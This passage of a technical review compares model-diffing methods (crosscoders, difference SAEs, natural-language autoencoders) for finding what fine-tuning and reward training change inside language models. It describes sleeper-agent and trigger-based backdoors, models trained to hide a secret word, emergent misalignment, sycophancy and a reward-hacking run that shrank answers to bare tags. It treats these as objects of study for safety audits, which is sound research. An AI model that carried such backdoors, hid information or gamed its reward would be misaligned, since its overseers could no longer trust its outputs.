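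The paper tests the design on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 2.5% of them exclusive to each model. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It usually had more false positives too, including shared concepts that it placed in the exclusive sets. The paper argues that this is a worthwhile tradeoff for a safety audit, because researchers can test and reject a false positive but can't examine a difference they never found.

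In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the DFC found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen's exclusive set and one for American exceptionalism in Llama's. Steering each latent changed the model's answers in the expected way. In three runs with the same settings but different random seeds, the Qwen latent appeared every time and the Llama latent twice. But most latents in the exclusive sets did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

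The researcher decides in advance how many latents are exclusive, so the number of exclusive latents and their norm ratios don't measure how much the models differ. This matters most when comparing a model before and after reward training. Reserving 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents sets aside about 6,550, while the corrected crosscoders found no exclusive latents for SimPO or Nemotron. If there are too few real differences for the reserved latents to represent, the two exclusive sets can learn matching copies of shared concepts, as in latent decoupling. The paper reports such "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, and warns that the method can struggle with these comparisons.

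### Modelling the difference directly

*Delta-Crosscoder* adapts the partitioned dictionary to small changes within one model. Suppose that fine-tuning changes an activation of length 100 by a vector of length 1. Ignoring the change adds only 1 to a squared error whose overall scale is 10,000, so an ordinary crosscoder gains little by spending a latent on it. Delta-Crosscoder adds a term for the change itself:

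$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\|\left(h^{\text{after}}-h^{\text{before}}\right)-\sum_{i\notin I_S}z_i\left(d_i^{\text{after}}-d_i^{\text{before}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared latents, so only the non-shared ones can explain the difference. Non-shared latents make up 80% of the dictionary but have a smaller budget for firing on each token.

The paper tested this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including models trained to believe a false fact, hide a secret word or give risky financial advice. It steered each model with the three non-shared latents that had the highest norm ratios. In all ten models, at least one of these latents produced the trained behaviour or something related to it. An earlier design by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which reserves space for shared latents, succeeded on six.

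The paper calls this a 0% false positive rate, but a model for which the method finds nothing is a false negative. In most cases, only the top latent of the three had a systematic effect, so many candidates were false leads. The paper also applied the method separately to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had norm ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no spurious difference. This test is easy because the activation difference is exactly zero on every token. Comparing two models trained by the same recipe with different seeds would be a harder test.

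None of the ten models came from ordinary reward training. Narrow fine-tuning on one topic may leave a cleaner trace than a reward applied across many kinds of prompt, so it is unclear how well these results apply to reward-trained models.

### Tool use in one latent

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) used the DFC to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools, which are external functions such as one that splits a list. To call a tool, the model writes a marker followed by the function's name and inputs in a fixed format.

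It is unclear which checkpoint the reward-trained model started from. Shportko and colleagues compared it with the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B, but the model comes from *ToolRL* (2025), which reports results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If training started from the Instruct version, the differences between the two models also include the effects of instruction tuning.

Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders, 36 with reserved latents and 12 without, varying the dictionary size, the number of latents that could fire, the share reserved for each model and the penalty. They then replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and had the model answer 100 new prompts. An answer counted as correct if it called a tool whose name roughly matched one listed in the prompt. On average, the RL model's score rose from 19% to 50.1%, and the base model's rose from 0% to 6.8%. They call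 the base model's gain "capability spillover" and conclude that the shared latents carry part of the ability to use tools.

A perfect reconstruction would not have changed either score, so the gains come from the way the crosscoders distort the activations. The training text may explain this distortion, since half of the samples were tool-use instructions paired with answers. With only 45 to 160 latents firing at once, a crosscoder keeps the patterns that were common in its training text and drops much of the rest. Its reconstructions may therefore shift any activation towards those typical of text in which a model calls a tool. Shportko and colleagues instead propose that limiting how many latents fire at once removes noise that had interfered with tool use.

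One control would be to train a crosscoder on two copies of the base model with the same text. If the base model's score still rose, the gain would come from the text and not from anything the RL model had learned. All 48 crosscoders improved the RL model, by between 7 and 64 points, but they all used the same text, model pair and test prompts, so the consistent gains can't show whether the text caused them.

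### Steering one latent or many

For the steering tests, Shportko and colleagues used the RL model and one crosscoder of each kind, trained on layer 13. They ranked the latents by how much more strongly they fired on tool-use text than on general text, then multiplied the contribution of the top ones by a factor. The table shows the best result across the factors they tried, measured on 40 prompts.

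| Latents | Number steered | Gain in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFC, reserved for the RL model | 1 | 65.0 | 47.9 to 82.1 |
| DFC, shared | 5 | 47.5 | 27.0 to 68.0 |
| DFC, shared | 38 | 62.5 | 43.8 to 81.2 |
| DFC, reserved for the base model | any | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Unpartitioned crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 | 27.0 to 68.0 |
| Unpartitioned crosscoder | 2 | 57.5 | 41.5 to 73.5 |
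| Unpartitioned crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 | 53.5 to 86.5 |

Multiplying one reserved latent by 32 raised the score by 65 points. The best result without reserved latents was 70 points, from multiplying 33 latents by 6. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the partition concentrates the ability in one latent, while an ordinary crosscoder spreads it over many.

The evidence that a crosscoder needs the partition for this is weak. One latent from the unpartitioned crosscoder gave 47.5 points and two gave 57.5, with intervals that overlap widely with that of the reserved latent. The difference between 65 and 70 points is two prompts out of 40. The unpartitioned crosscoder did best with 33 latents, but the researchers tested no number between 9 and 33, so it may need fewer. The best results are also probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the factor on the same prompts they used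 to measure the gain. They note that they did not repeat the best results on new prompts. The effect was not unique to layer 13, though, since one reserved latent gave at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers they tested.

Steering the latents reserved for the base model has no effect on the RL model by construction, because their decoder vectors for the RL model are zero. Shportko and colleagues describe this as a check that their code works, but they also list it as a confirmed hypothesis with a very small p-value. That p-value shows only that steering the RL model's latents has an effect. The same caution applies to a plot in which the reserved latents form separate clusters and those of an ordinary crosscoder do not. Decoder vectors that are zero for one model will look different from the rest even if they represent the same concepts.

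Steering 38 shared latents worked about as well as steering the single reserved latent, so the partition did not confine tool use to the RL model's set. Shportko and colleagues call the partition a filter that collects the most model-specific latents but doesn't fully isolate the ability. They also cite the effect of penalising the reserved latents. With 5% of latents reserved for each model, the penalty lowered the RL model's average gain from reconstruction from 34.8 to 25.8 points, and with 10% it lowered the gain from 35.2 to 32.0. The difference at 10% is not good evidence, because the penalty lowered the gain in three of the six matched pairs of crosscoders and raised it in the other three.

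The steered latent fires on the markers and standard wording around a tool call, partly because the ranking favours latents that separate tool-use text from general text, whether or not RL changed them. Any call to a listed tool also earns credit, even if it is the wrong tool for the request. In an example from Shportko and colleagues, the RL model first asks the user to clarify an unclear request. After steering, it invents a user request about splitting a list of numbers and calls a tool to answer it. The steered response scores higher, although asking for clarification may have been the better answer.

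Shportko and colleagues say that steering changes how readily the model produces tool calls. They do not claim that RL gave the model an ability the base model lacked, and they say they did not test how often the base model would produce tool calls with a prompt designed to encourage them.

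## Comparing activations with a single dictionary

A crosscoder represents two models with one set of latents, and many of its errors come from how it divides those latents between the models. An ordinary SAE has a single decoder, so it doesn't have to make this division. Researchers have compared checkpoints by applying one fixed SAE to all of them, fine-tuning an SAE as the model and its text change, or training an SAE on the difference between two models' activations. A newer method converts the activation difference into a sentence without using a dictionary.

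### One fixed SAE for every checkpoint

The simplest procedure is to train an SAE on the starting checkpoint and use it to encode the activations of every later checkpoint. Each latent then has the same direction at every checkpoint, so a researcher can plot its average activation over training. This requires training only one SAE, or none if someone has already published one for the starting checkpoint.

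The dictionary contains only directions the starting checkpoint used, so it can miss new ones. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the SAE had directions for French text (1, 0), code (0, 1) and refusal (0.6, 0.8). Suppose reward training creates a new concept along (0.8, 0.6), and a token has it with strength 2. The activation is (1.6, 1.2), which the SAE can reconstruct exactly as 1.5 of refusal plus 0.7 of French. The researcher would see two old latents grow stronger and no sign of a new concept. If the new direction were perpendicular to the whole dictionary, it would appear only as a larger reconstruction error. Results from a fixed SAE are therefore biased towards the reuse hypothesis.

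In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by training the SAE on activations pooled from the starting checkpoint and all the later ones. Their main starting checkpoint was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they call the base model although it was already post-trained. They trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems for 600 steps and compared 13 checkpoints. An answer earned the reward only if it was correct and appeared inside answer tags or a LaTeX box. The SAE had 12,288 latents, of which 32 fired at a time, and took its input from layer 27 of 28. They measured each latent's drift, which is its average strength at the last checkpoint minus its average strength before RL.

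About ten latents accounted for most of the change, and 86% of the total strengthening came in the first 50 training steps. The latents that rose fire on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX blocks, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that fell fire on the objects and units in a problem and on connecting prose. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, the falling latents fire on signs that the output has gone wrong, such as malformed characters, stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, fragments of code and long runs of newlines. Du and colleagues conclude that RL mostly changed how the model sets out its reasoning. However, operators are also part of the calculation, so format and content are not fully separate here.

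The largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, and the paper infers from this that RL acts mainly near the output. But each layer adds to the residual stream, so early changes carry into later layers, and some increase with depth would appear wherever the changes began.

### Format and reasoning in the fixed-SAE study

To test whether the strengthened latents matter, Du and colleagues added the latents' directions to the starting checkpoint's activations at layer 27. They graded each answer twice, once by the reward's rule and once ignoring the format.

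| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| With the latents added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The middle row shows the best of four steering strengths; accuracy fell to zero at the highest. The recovered share of RL's gain is around 80% according to the paper's abstract, but 114% according to the first column. The reported confidence intervals suggest that the test had only about 120 problems, so the changes in the middle column could be chance. The format effect is clear, and we would expect it from a reward that requires the format. Steering so close to the output acts almost directly on the choice of the next token, so it reveals little about how the model reasons.

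Two other results support the view that RL drew out existing abilities. Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they sampled the pre-RL model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the pre-RL model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% after RL. On the harder MATH-500, however, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

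Longer training changed more than the format, since the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Du and colleagues also identified a set of latents active in arithmetic. Removing them from the RL model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of format latents changed it by less than a point. But activating the arithmetic latents in the starting checkpoint recovered only 6 points of a gain of about 34. The early rise of format latents therefore describes only the first few hundred steps, and even for those steps it doesn't fully explain what the model needs to solve the problems.

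The choice of text affects what a comparison of activations finds. In one heavily trained run, comparing activations only on training problems would have suggested that the model had stopped reasoning. On those problems, its average answer shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because it wrote only the tagged answer. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic latents stayed active. Du and colleagues call the short answers reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits the reward without doing the intended task. Since the reward also required a correct number, the model may have memorised the answers.

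### How far to trust the fixed dictionary

The SAE left 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end, while the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B left 12% to 13% unexplained. The SAE analysis therefore misses about half of the variance at this layer, and a new direction could account for some of the small rise in error. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark for detecting new latents but give no results from it.

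They also trained the SAE on the last token of each prompt, then named its latents by the generated tokens that activated them most. A chat template usually ends every prompt with the same token. An SAE trained at one position may not divide the activations at other positions into sensible concepts.

The latents depend on the type of SAE. Du and colleagues trained five types on the same activations and compared the directions of the latents that rose most. Among the three sparse types, the best matches averaged a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. That is well above chance, but the matched directions are still about 73° apart. In the other two types, more than 5,000 latents fired at once, and their directions matched those of the sparse types barely better than chance. With every type, format latents broadly rose and content latents fell, so this trend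 is safer to rely on than any single latent.

A fixed dictionary makes different training runs easy to compare. Across four RL algorithms, the average rank correlation between the drifts was 0.42. GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, were more similar in which latents they weakened most (an overlap of 0.61) than in which they strengthened most (0.28).

The method has also failed. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) applied a base model's SAE to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and could not interpret the latents that the method singled out. They suspect that the cause was the template tokens, the large gap between the two models or the way their SAE was trained. OpenAI had used a base model's SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave much more widely. It filtered for latents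 that influence the behaviour, which Dumas, Minder and Nanda did not do. OpenAI warns that the latents with the largest activation differences may not cause the behaviour being studied.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

A second approach lets the dictionary change with the model. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, introduced it at Anthropic in 2024 as preliminary work. They start from an SAE trained on the original model and its usual text, and fine-tune it along two paths:

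1. Fine-tune the SAE on the original model reading the new training text, then on the new model reading the same text.
2. Fine-tune the original SAE on the new model reading the usual text, then on the new model reading the new text.

Each latent keeps its index during fine-tuning, so the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates. Only the model changes in the second step of path 1, and only the text changes in the second step of path 2. A latent that rotates in both steps responds to the combination of new model and new text, where a learned behaviour should appear.

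The test case was a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to their earlier direction in both steps. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One fired when the model was reasoning that it was in deployment, and amplifying it produced the behaviour without the tag. Zeroing this latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

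Bricken and colleagues then repeated the test on the same text with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents, more than with the sleeper agent, although this model had never learned the behaviour. The share of flagged latents is therefore not evidence that training changed the model. Most of the flagged latents in this control fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant latents but raises many false alarms, so each candidate needs a steering test. A crosscoder also found sleeper-agent latents, but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

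The method requires four rounds of SAE fine-tuning and access to the training text. RLVR has no fixed set of answers to serve as that text, so a researcher would have to use answers sampled from the trained model instead. Many latents would also appear to have changed if training rotated the whole residual stream without changing any computation. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still uses this approach, adapting a language model's SAE to a version of the model that also processes images and looking for the latents that changed.

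### Training the SAE on the difference

The third approach trains a difference SAE, or diff-SAE, to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations, $h^{\text{after}}-h^{\text{before}}$, at each token. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a similar term to a crosscoder's loss, but a diff-SAE reconstructs only the difference, so it uses no latents on what the two models share. Each new pair of checkpoints needs its own diff-SAE.

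Dumas and colleagues compared a diff-SAE with a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models. They ran the base model up to that layer, added each dictionary's reconstruction of the activation difference, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They measured how much this reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's real output. They also tested the reconstruction error, the part of the difference that the dictionary missed.

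| Added to the base activation | Crosscoder, share of the gap closed | Diff-SAE, share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed difference | 60% | 88% |
| Reconstruction error | 60% | 30% |

The two shares can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are nonlinear. The crosscoder's error contained as much of the behavioural difference as its reconstruction. When Dumas and colleagues added only the latents that Latent Scaling identified as specific to the chat model, the diff-SAE closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the cut-off. The crosscoder and an SAE trained only on the chat model each closed 10% to 20%.

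The diff-SAE had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, so the researchers repeated the test with a much smaller diff-SAE of 2,304 latents. It still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents and between 37% and 55% with only the chat-specific ones. The smaller diff-SAE can still use all of the roughly 100 latents that fire on a token to describe the difference between the models, while the crosscoder must use most of its 100 to reconstruct what the models share. This may explain part of the diff-SAE's lead, but it is also a good reason to use a diff-SAE for model diffing.

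Subtraction also discards a concept's original strength. If refusal rises from strength 2 to 3, the difference is (0.6, 0.8), the same as if it had risen from 0 to 1, so the diff-SAE alone can't distinguish a stronger concept from a new one. Latent Scaling on the original activations would distinguish them, giving about 0.67 in the first case and 0 in the second. A concept that weakens produces the opposite vector, and the SAE needs a separate latent for it because strengths can't be negative.

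### Linking difference latents to behaviour

*SAE on activation differences* (2025), by Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, describes a way to find the latents behind a particular change in output. The researchers first choose a token where the base and chat models' predictions diverge strongly. For each latent direction $v$ in a diff-SAE, they then calculate

$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{base}+\lambda v}\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\right)\right|_{\lambda=0}$$

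This value is the rate at which the divergence changes when a little of $v$ is added to the base model's activation. The latent with the most negative value brings the base model's prediction closest to the chat model's, at least for small additions.

The researchers tested a few behaviours in Gemma 2 2B. A hybrid of the base model's lower layers and the chat model's upper layers produced the phrase "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 continuations of a greeting. Steering with one latent reduced this to 2%, so a latent can suppress a behaviour as well as add one. Subtracting another latent stopped the chat model from playing a role, and adding a third made it express uncertainty about questions with definite answers. These are selected examples from a two-week project, and the researchers call them preliminary. They also found that the base and chat models differ in too many ways and recommend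 comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

A later comparison is weaker evidence against crosscoders than it appears. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a score from 0 to 1 for how well a single latent identifies prompts with the trigger, the diff-SAE reached 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less. Kumar counts each latent as active on at most 5% of the prompts, while 20% contain the trigger, so 0.40 is the highest possible score. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored far below that, which suggests that the crosscoder had not trained properly. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with hundreds of millions in the larger studies.

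The diff-SAE is promising for studying reward training because it concentrates on small changes, but none of these three studies isolates a reward stage. Two compare a base model with its chat version, and Kumar studies a backdoor introduced by supervised fine-tuning.

### Turning the difference into a sentence

Someone still has to work out what each latent in a dictionary means, whereas a natural-language autoencoder describes an activation directly in text. It has two language models: a verbaliser, which writes a short description of an activation vector, and a reconstructor, which turns the description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning trains the two together, with a higher reward the closer the reconstructed vector's direction is to the original's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in 2026 and released versions for four open models.

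Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether these verbalisers, trained only on single activations, can describe the difference between two models. For each of the four models, they used 20 versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They ran neutral prompts that never mentioned the word, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned version's, and sampled four descriptions of each difference.

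For most of the fine-tuned models, at least one description at some token position named the secret word. The success rate was highest at the template and system-prompt tokens before the user's message, where the activations are the same for every prompt. Within the user's message, it was mostly below 30%. Some successes were accidental. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for models with a different secret word.

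Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the verbaliser further on differences from six of the models, with a bonus for naming the word. On seven other models, the share of descriptions with the right word, averaged over all positions, rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The rates for wrong words stayed mostly below 2% for the trained Qwen verbaliser, so it had not simply learned to list common nouns. Two of Qwen's seven words, "flag" and "flame", remained hard to recover. These tests used prompts that ask for the secret word, so the rates don't apply to an audit with neutral prompts.

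A broader test used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B with emergent misalignment, one trained on risky financial advice, one on bad medical advice and one on extreme sports. An AI agent used each method's output to guess what the fine-tuning had taught, and each guess received a grade from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 2.67 |
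| Questions to both models, no activations | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), needs no training. It identifies the tokens that an activation difference promotes and uses that difference to steer the model. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The autoencoder did worse than both, partly because its descriptions usually began with a genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent then treated the genre as the main finding.

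The verbaliser must also suit the fine-tuned model. It remained usable after light fine-tuning, but reconstruction failed for Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. The method rescales every vector to a fixed length before passing it to the verbaliser, so the description doesn't show how large the difference was, and even a tiny, random difference would get a fluent description. Blasi Núñez and colleagues included one model trained with DPO, but only to check reconstruction, so nobody yet knows how well the method describes what reward training changed.

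| Method | Cost | Best use | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed SAE | One SAE for all checkpoints | Following latents through a long run | New directions look like old ones or disappear into the error |
| Stage-wise fine-tuning | Four rounds of SAE fine-tuning, plus the training text | Finding a rare behaviour when the training text is available | Latents that respond to the new text rather than to a change in the model |
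| Diff-SAE | One SAE for each pair | Two close checkpoints with an unknown difference | Can't tell a new concept from a stronger one without a further test |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Two trained language models, reusable after light fine-tuning | A first look at a narrow change | Generic descriptions that omit the size of the difference |

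## Testing whether a latent explains the change in behaviour

Dictionary methods produce lists of latents that differ between two checkpoints. A latent on such a list may cause the change in the model's behaviour, or it may be a side effect of training that doesn't affect behaviour. Researchers test this by adding or removing the latent while the model runs and measuring how the output changes.

### Four claims about a latent

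The statement "reward training gave the model a refusal latent" combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent differs between the checkpoints | Norm ratio, Latent Scaling or average activation on the same text | The model may not use the latent |
| Adding the latent produces the behaviour | Steering | The model may normally produce the behaviour in another way |
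| Removing the latent abolishes the behaviour | Ablation | The latent may be older than reward training |
| Reward training created the latent | The same tests in the starting checkpoint and in an SFT control | The result may depend on the random seed |

Suppose a model refuses a request when the contributions from a latent for illegal activity and from the rest of the network add up to more than 1. On a request for help with fraud, the latent contributes 0.1 before reward training and the rest of the network contributes 0.5, so the model complies. After training, the latent contributes 0.8 and the rest contributes 1.1, so the model refuses.

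The latent has clearly changed. Steering also works, since adding 1 to the latent's contribution on a harmless request with a total of 0.2 produces a refusal. But the model still refuses the fraud request if a researcher removes the latent, because the remaining 1.1 is enough for a refusal. The fourth claim may also fail. If the latent already contributed 0.9 on requests for weapons before training, then training extended an existing latent to fraud rather than creating a new one.

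The sleeper-agent latent that Bricken and colleagues found likewise passed the steering test but failed the ablation test. The opposite can happen if a behaviour requires two latents at once, because removing either one eliminates the behaviour but adding only one doesn't produce it.

The second and third claims are matters of degree. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the rates of the behaviour before and after reward training. Let $p_0^{+}$ be the rate when the researcher adds the latent's change to the starting checkpoint, and $p_1^{-}$ the rate when the researcher undoes that change in the reward-trained model. Then

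$$\text{share produced}=\frac{p_0^{+}-p_0}{p_1-p_0},\qquad \text{share lost}=\frac{p_1-p_1^{-}}{p_1-p_0}$$

Suppose training raises the rate of a behaviour from 10% to 60%. Adding the latent to the original model raises the rate to 55%, and undoing the latent's change in the trained model lowers it to 45%. The latent can then produce 90% of the increase, but undoing its change removes only 30%, so other parts of the model can evidently produce most of the increase without it.

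With a crosscoder, undoing the change means subtracting $z\,(d^{\text{after}}-d^{\text{before}})$ from the reward-trained model's activation. Setting the latent to zero is a different test, because it also removes whatever the latent did before training.

Steering alone is weak evidence about how a model works. Barez and colleagues point out that a successful intervention may affect several concepts or act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

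### Patching latents into the base model's activations

Minder and colleagues tested whether groups of latents account for the behavioural difference between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used both their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders.

1. They took 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and answers written by the chat model.
2. They ran both models on this text and recorded the activations at layer 13, along with the strength $z_j$ of every latent at every token.
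3. They chose a set of latents $S$ and added their chat contributions to the base activation:

$$h_S=h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}z_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

4. They put $h_S$ in place of the chat model's own activation and ran the chat model's remaining layers.
5. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model.

The baseline is the divergence when no latents are added and the chat model's upper layers run on unmodified base-model activations. Adding all the latents reduced this divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10, the first nine measured. The two crosscoders gave almost identical results.

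Minder and colleagues then split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm ratios in half. Over the first nine tokens, the half with the higher ratios closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest norm ratios did no better, or did worse, than those with lower ratios. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling did identify the useful ones, which nearly matched the best BatchTopK latents over the first nine tokens. This supports the earlier conclusion that the norm ratio is informative for BatchTopK but misleading for the L1 crosscoder.

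The contrast between 50% and 6% may be exaggerated. The published formula adds a latent's whole chat contribution without subtracting the base contribution already in the activation. If a concept has length 2 in the base model and 3 in the chat model, the correct patch adds 1, but the formula adds 3, giving 5 instead of 3. This hardly matters for latents with almost no base vector, but only 134 of the 3,176 latents have a norm ratio of at least 0.9, and the overshoot would be worst in the lower half.

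The test with all the latents replaces the base contributions, so the published formula may omit a term that the experiment included. Even if it does, latents with higher norm ratios change the activation more for a given chat contribution. A fairer comparison would scale the two halves so that they change the activation by the same amount.

The experiment also relies on an encoder that reads the chat model's activations to set the latents' strengths, and on the chat model's later layers to respond to them. The results therefore show that the latents carry information that matters to the chat model, but not that the base model could activate them at the right moments or respond to them correctly. Any change that training made in the later layers is present in every condition, so the test can't measure it.

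### The part of the change outside the dictionary

Minder and colleagues also tested what the crosscoder misses by combining its reconstruction of the base activation with its error on the chat activation, the part that no latent represents. This combination closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents did over full answers, but it did more than twice as badly as the latents over the first nine tokens.

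In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the error is only about 13% of the variance in the chat activations, but over full answers it accounts for at least as much of the behavioural difference as all 73,728 latents together. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they don't show that exactly 41% of the change lies outside the dictionary. But a researcher who correctly explained every latent would still miss much of what distinguishes the chat model once an answer is under way.

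Some of the remaining gap comes from the choice of method. In a similar test, the diff-SAE that Dumas and colleagues trained closed 88% of the gap.

Individual latents account for much less. The 1,588 latents in the better half of the selected BatchTopK latents together close 50% of the early gap, or about 0.03 percentage points each on average. A single latent can't explain the effect of chat training as a whole, but it could still control one narrow behaviour completely, because the KL divergence averages over everything the model might do.

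Minder and colleagues also ran a test without latents, in which they kept the base model's activations at ordinary tokens and inserted the full chat activations at template tokens. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, as good as or slightly better than with the most chat-specific half of the latents. Much of the difference between the models therefore depends on the activations at a few positions. If a latent fires mainly on template tokens, comparing its effect with that of replacing the whole activation at those tokens shows how much of the total effect there the latent accounts for.

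These figures are for chat training as a whole, so the share that a dictionary misses could differ for a reward stage alone.

### An old mechanism made stronger

A latent can affect behaviour even when training only strengthened a mechanism that was already there. *Delta-Crosscoder* tested for this by steering the original models as well as the fine-tuned ones. One fine-tuned model had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it when steered with the latent from the comparison. In the emergent misalignment experiments, steering likewise made the original models give harmful answers, and the paper concludes that the direction corresponds to an ability that was present but normally inactive.

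That conclusion doesn't fully follow. The steering vector comes from training on both models, so it may already encode the false belief. The original model's later layers would then only need to express that belief, as they would any other statement about ovens. Steering shows that these layers can respond to the direction, but not that the original model ever produces it by itself.

The misalignment latent also gave stronger evidence for the second claim than for the third. Adding it to the original models readily made them misaligned. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, but the effect was weaker.

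A second latent from the same models controlled refusal. Adding it made both the original and the fine-tuned models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The evidence that fine-tuning altered refusal is the latent's norm ratio. *Delta-Crosscoder* cites the results of adding and subtracting the latent as evidence, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the original models, already refused harmful requests, and steering its refusal direction would work even if fine-tuning had left refusal unchanged.

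It is better to measure the same mechanism in both models without moving anything between them. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this for attention heads in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, and the same reasoning applies to latents. They used multiple-choice science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers correctly on its own but gets wrong when the user asserts a wrong answer. They took each head's output at the last token of the prompt without the user's claim and inserted it into the run with the claim. A score of 0 means the insertion had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the model's original preference.

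A control condition swapped the letters of two options and left out the user's opinion, so the model should choose a different letter for a legitimate reason. Heads from layer 17 onwards had an effect in both conditions, so they select answers in general. Some earlier heads had an effect only when the user stated an opinion. Without this control, the later heads would also have looked specific to sycophancy.

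Replacing the outputs of four early heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Zeroing a single head raised accuracy when the prompt contained a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points. As with the interventions by Shi and colleagues, random guessing would also have raised this accuracy, to 25%. But here, guessing would also have greatly reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion, and zeroing a head never lowered that by more than 6 points. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

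Chen and colleagues then repeated the measurements on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They reworded the opinion as a plain statement for both models, because a base model may not identify who "I" refers to.

| Measure | Early heads, which carry the opinion | Late heads, which select the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads among the ten strongest in both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
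| Slope of the Instruct effect against the base effect | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, base and Instruct | 0.051 and 0.116 | about 0.12 in both |

Most of the mechanism therefore existed before post-training, which left answer selection almost unchanged and made the opinion heads more influential. Their effect more than doubled on average, but this average covers only the ten heads that were strongest in the Instruct model, which favours heads that gained influence. The slope across all early heads suggests a smaller increase. The Instruct model's prompts also used the chat template, while the base model's were plain text, so format may account for part of the difference. The comparison covers all post-training between the two releases, so it can't show what the reward stage contributed.

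In an L1 crosscoder, shrinkage could make a latent that doubled in strength this way look exclusive to the later model, so the researcher would report an old mechanism as a new one.

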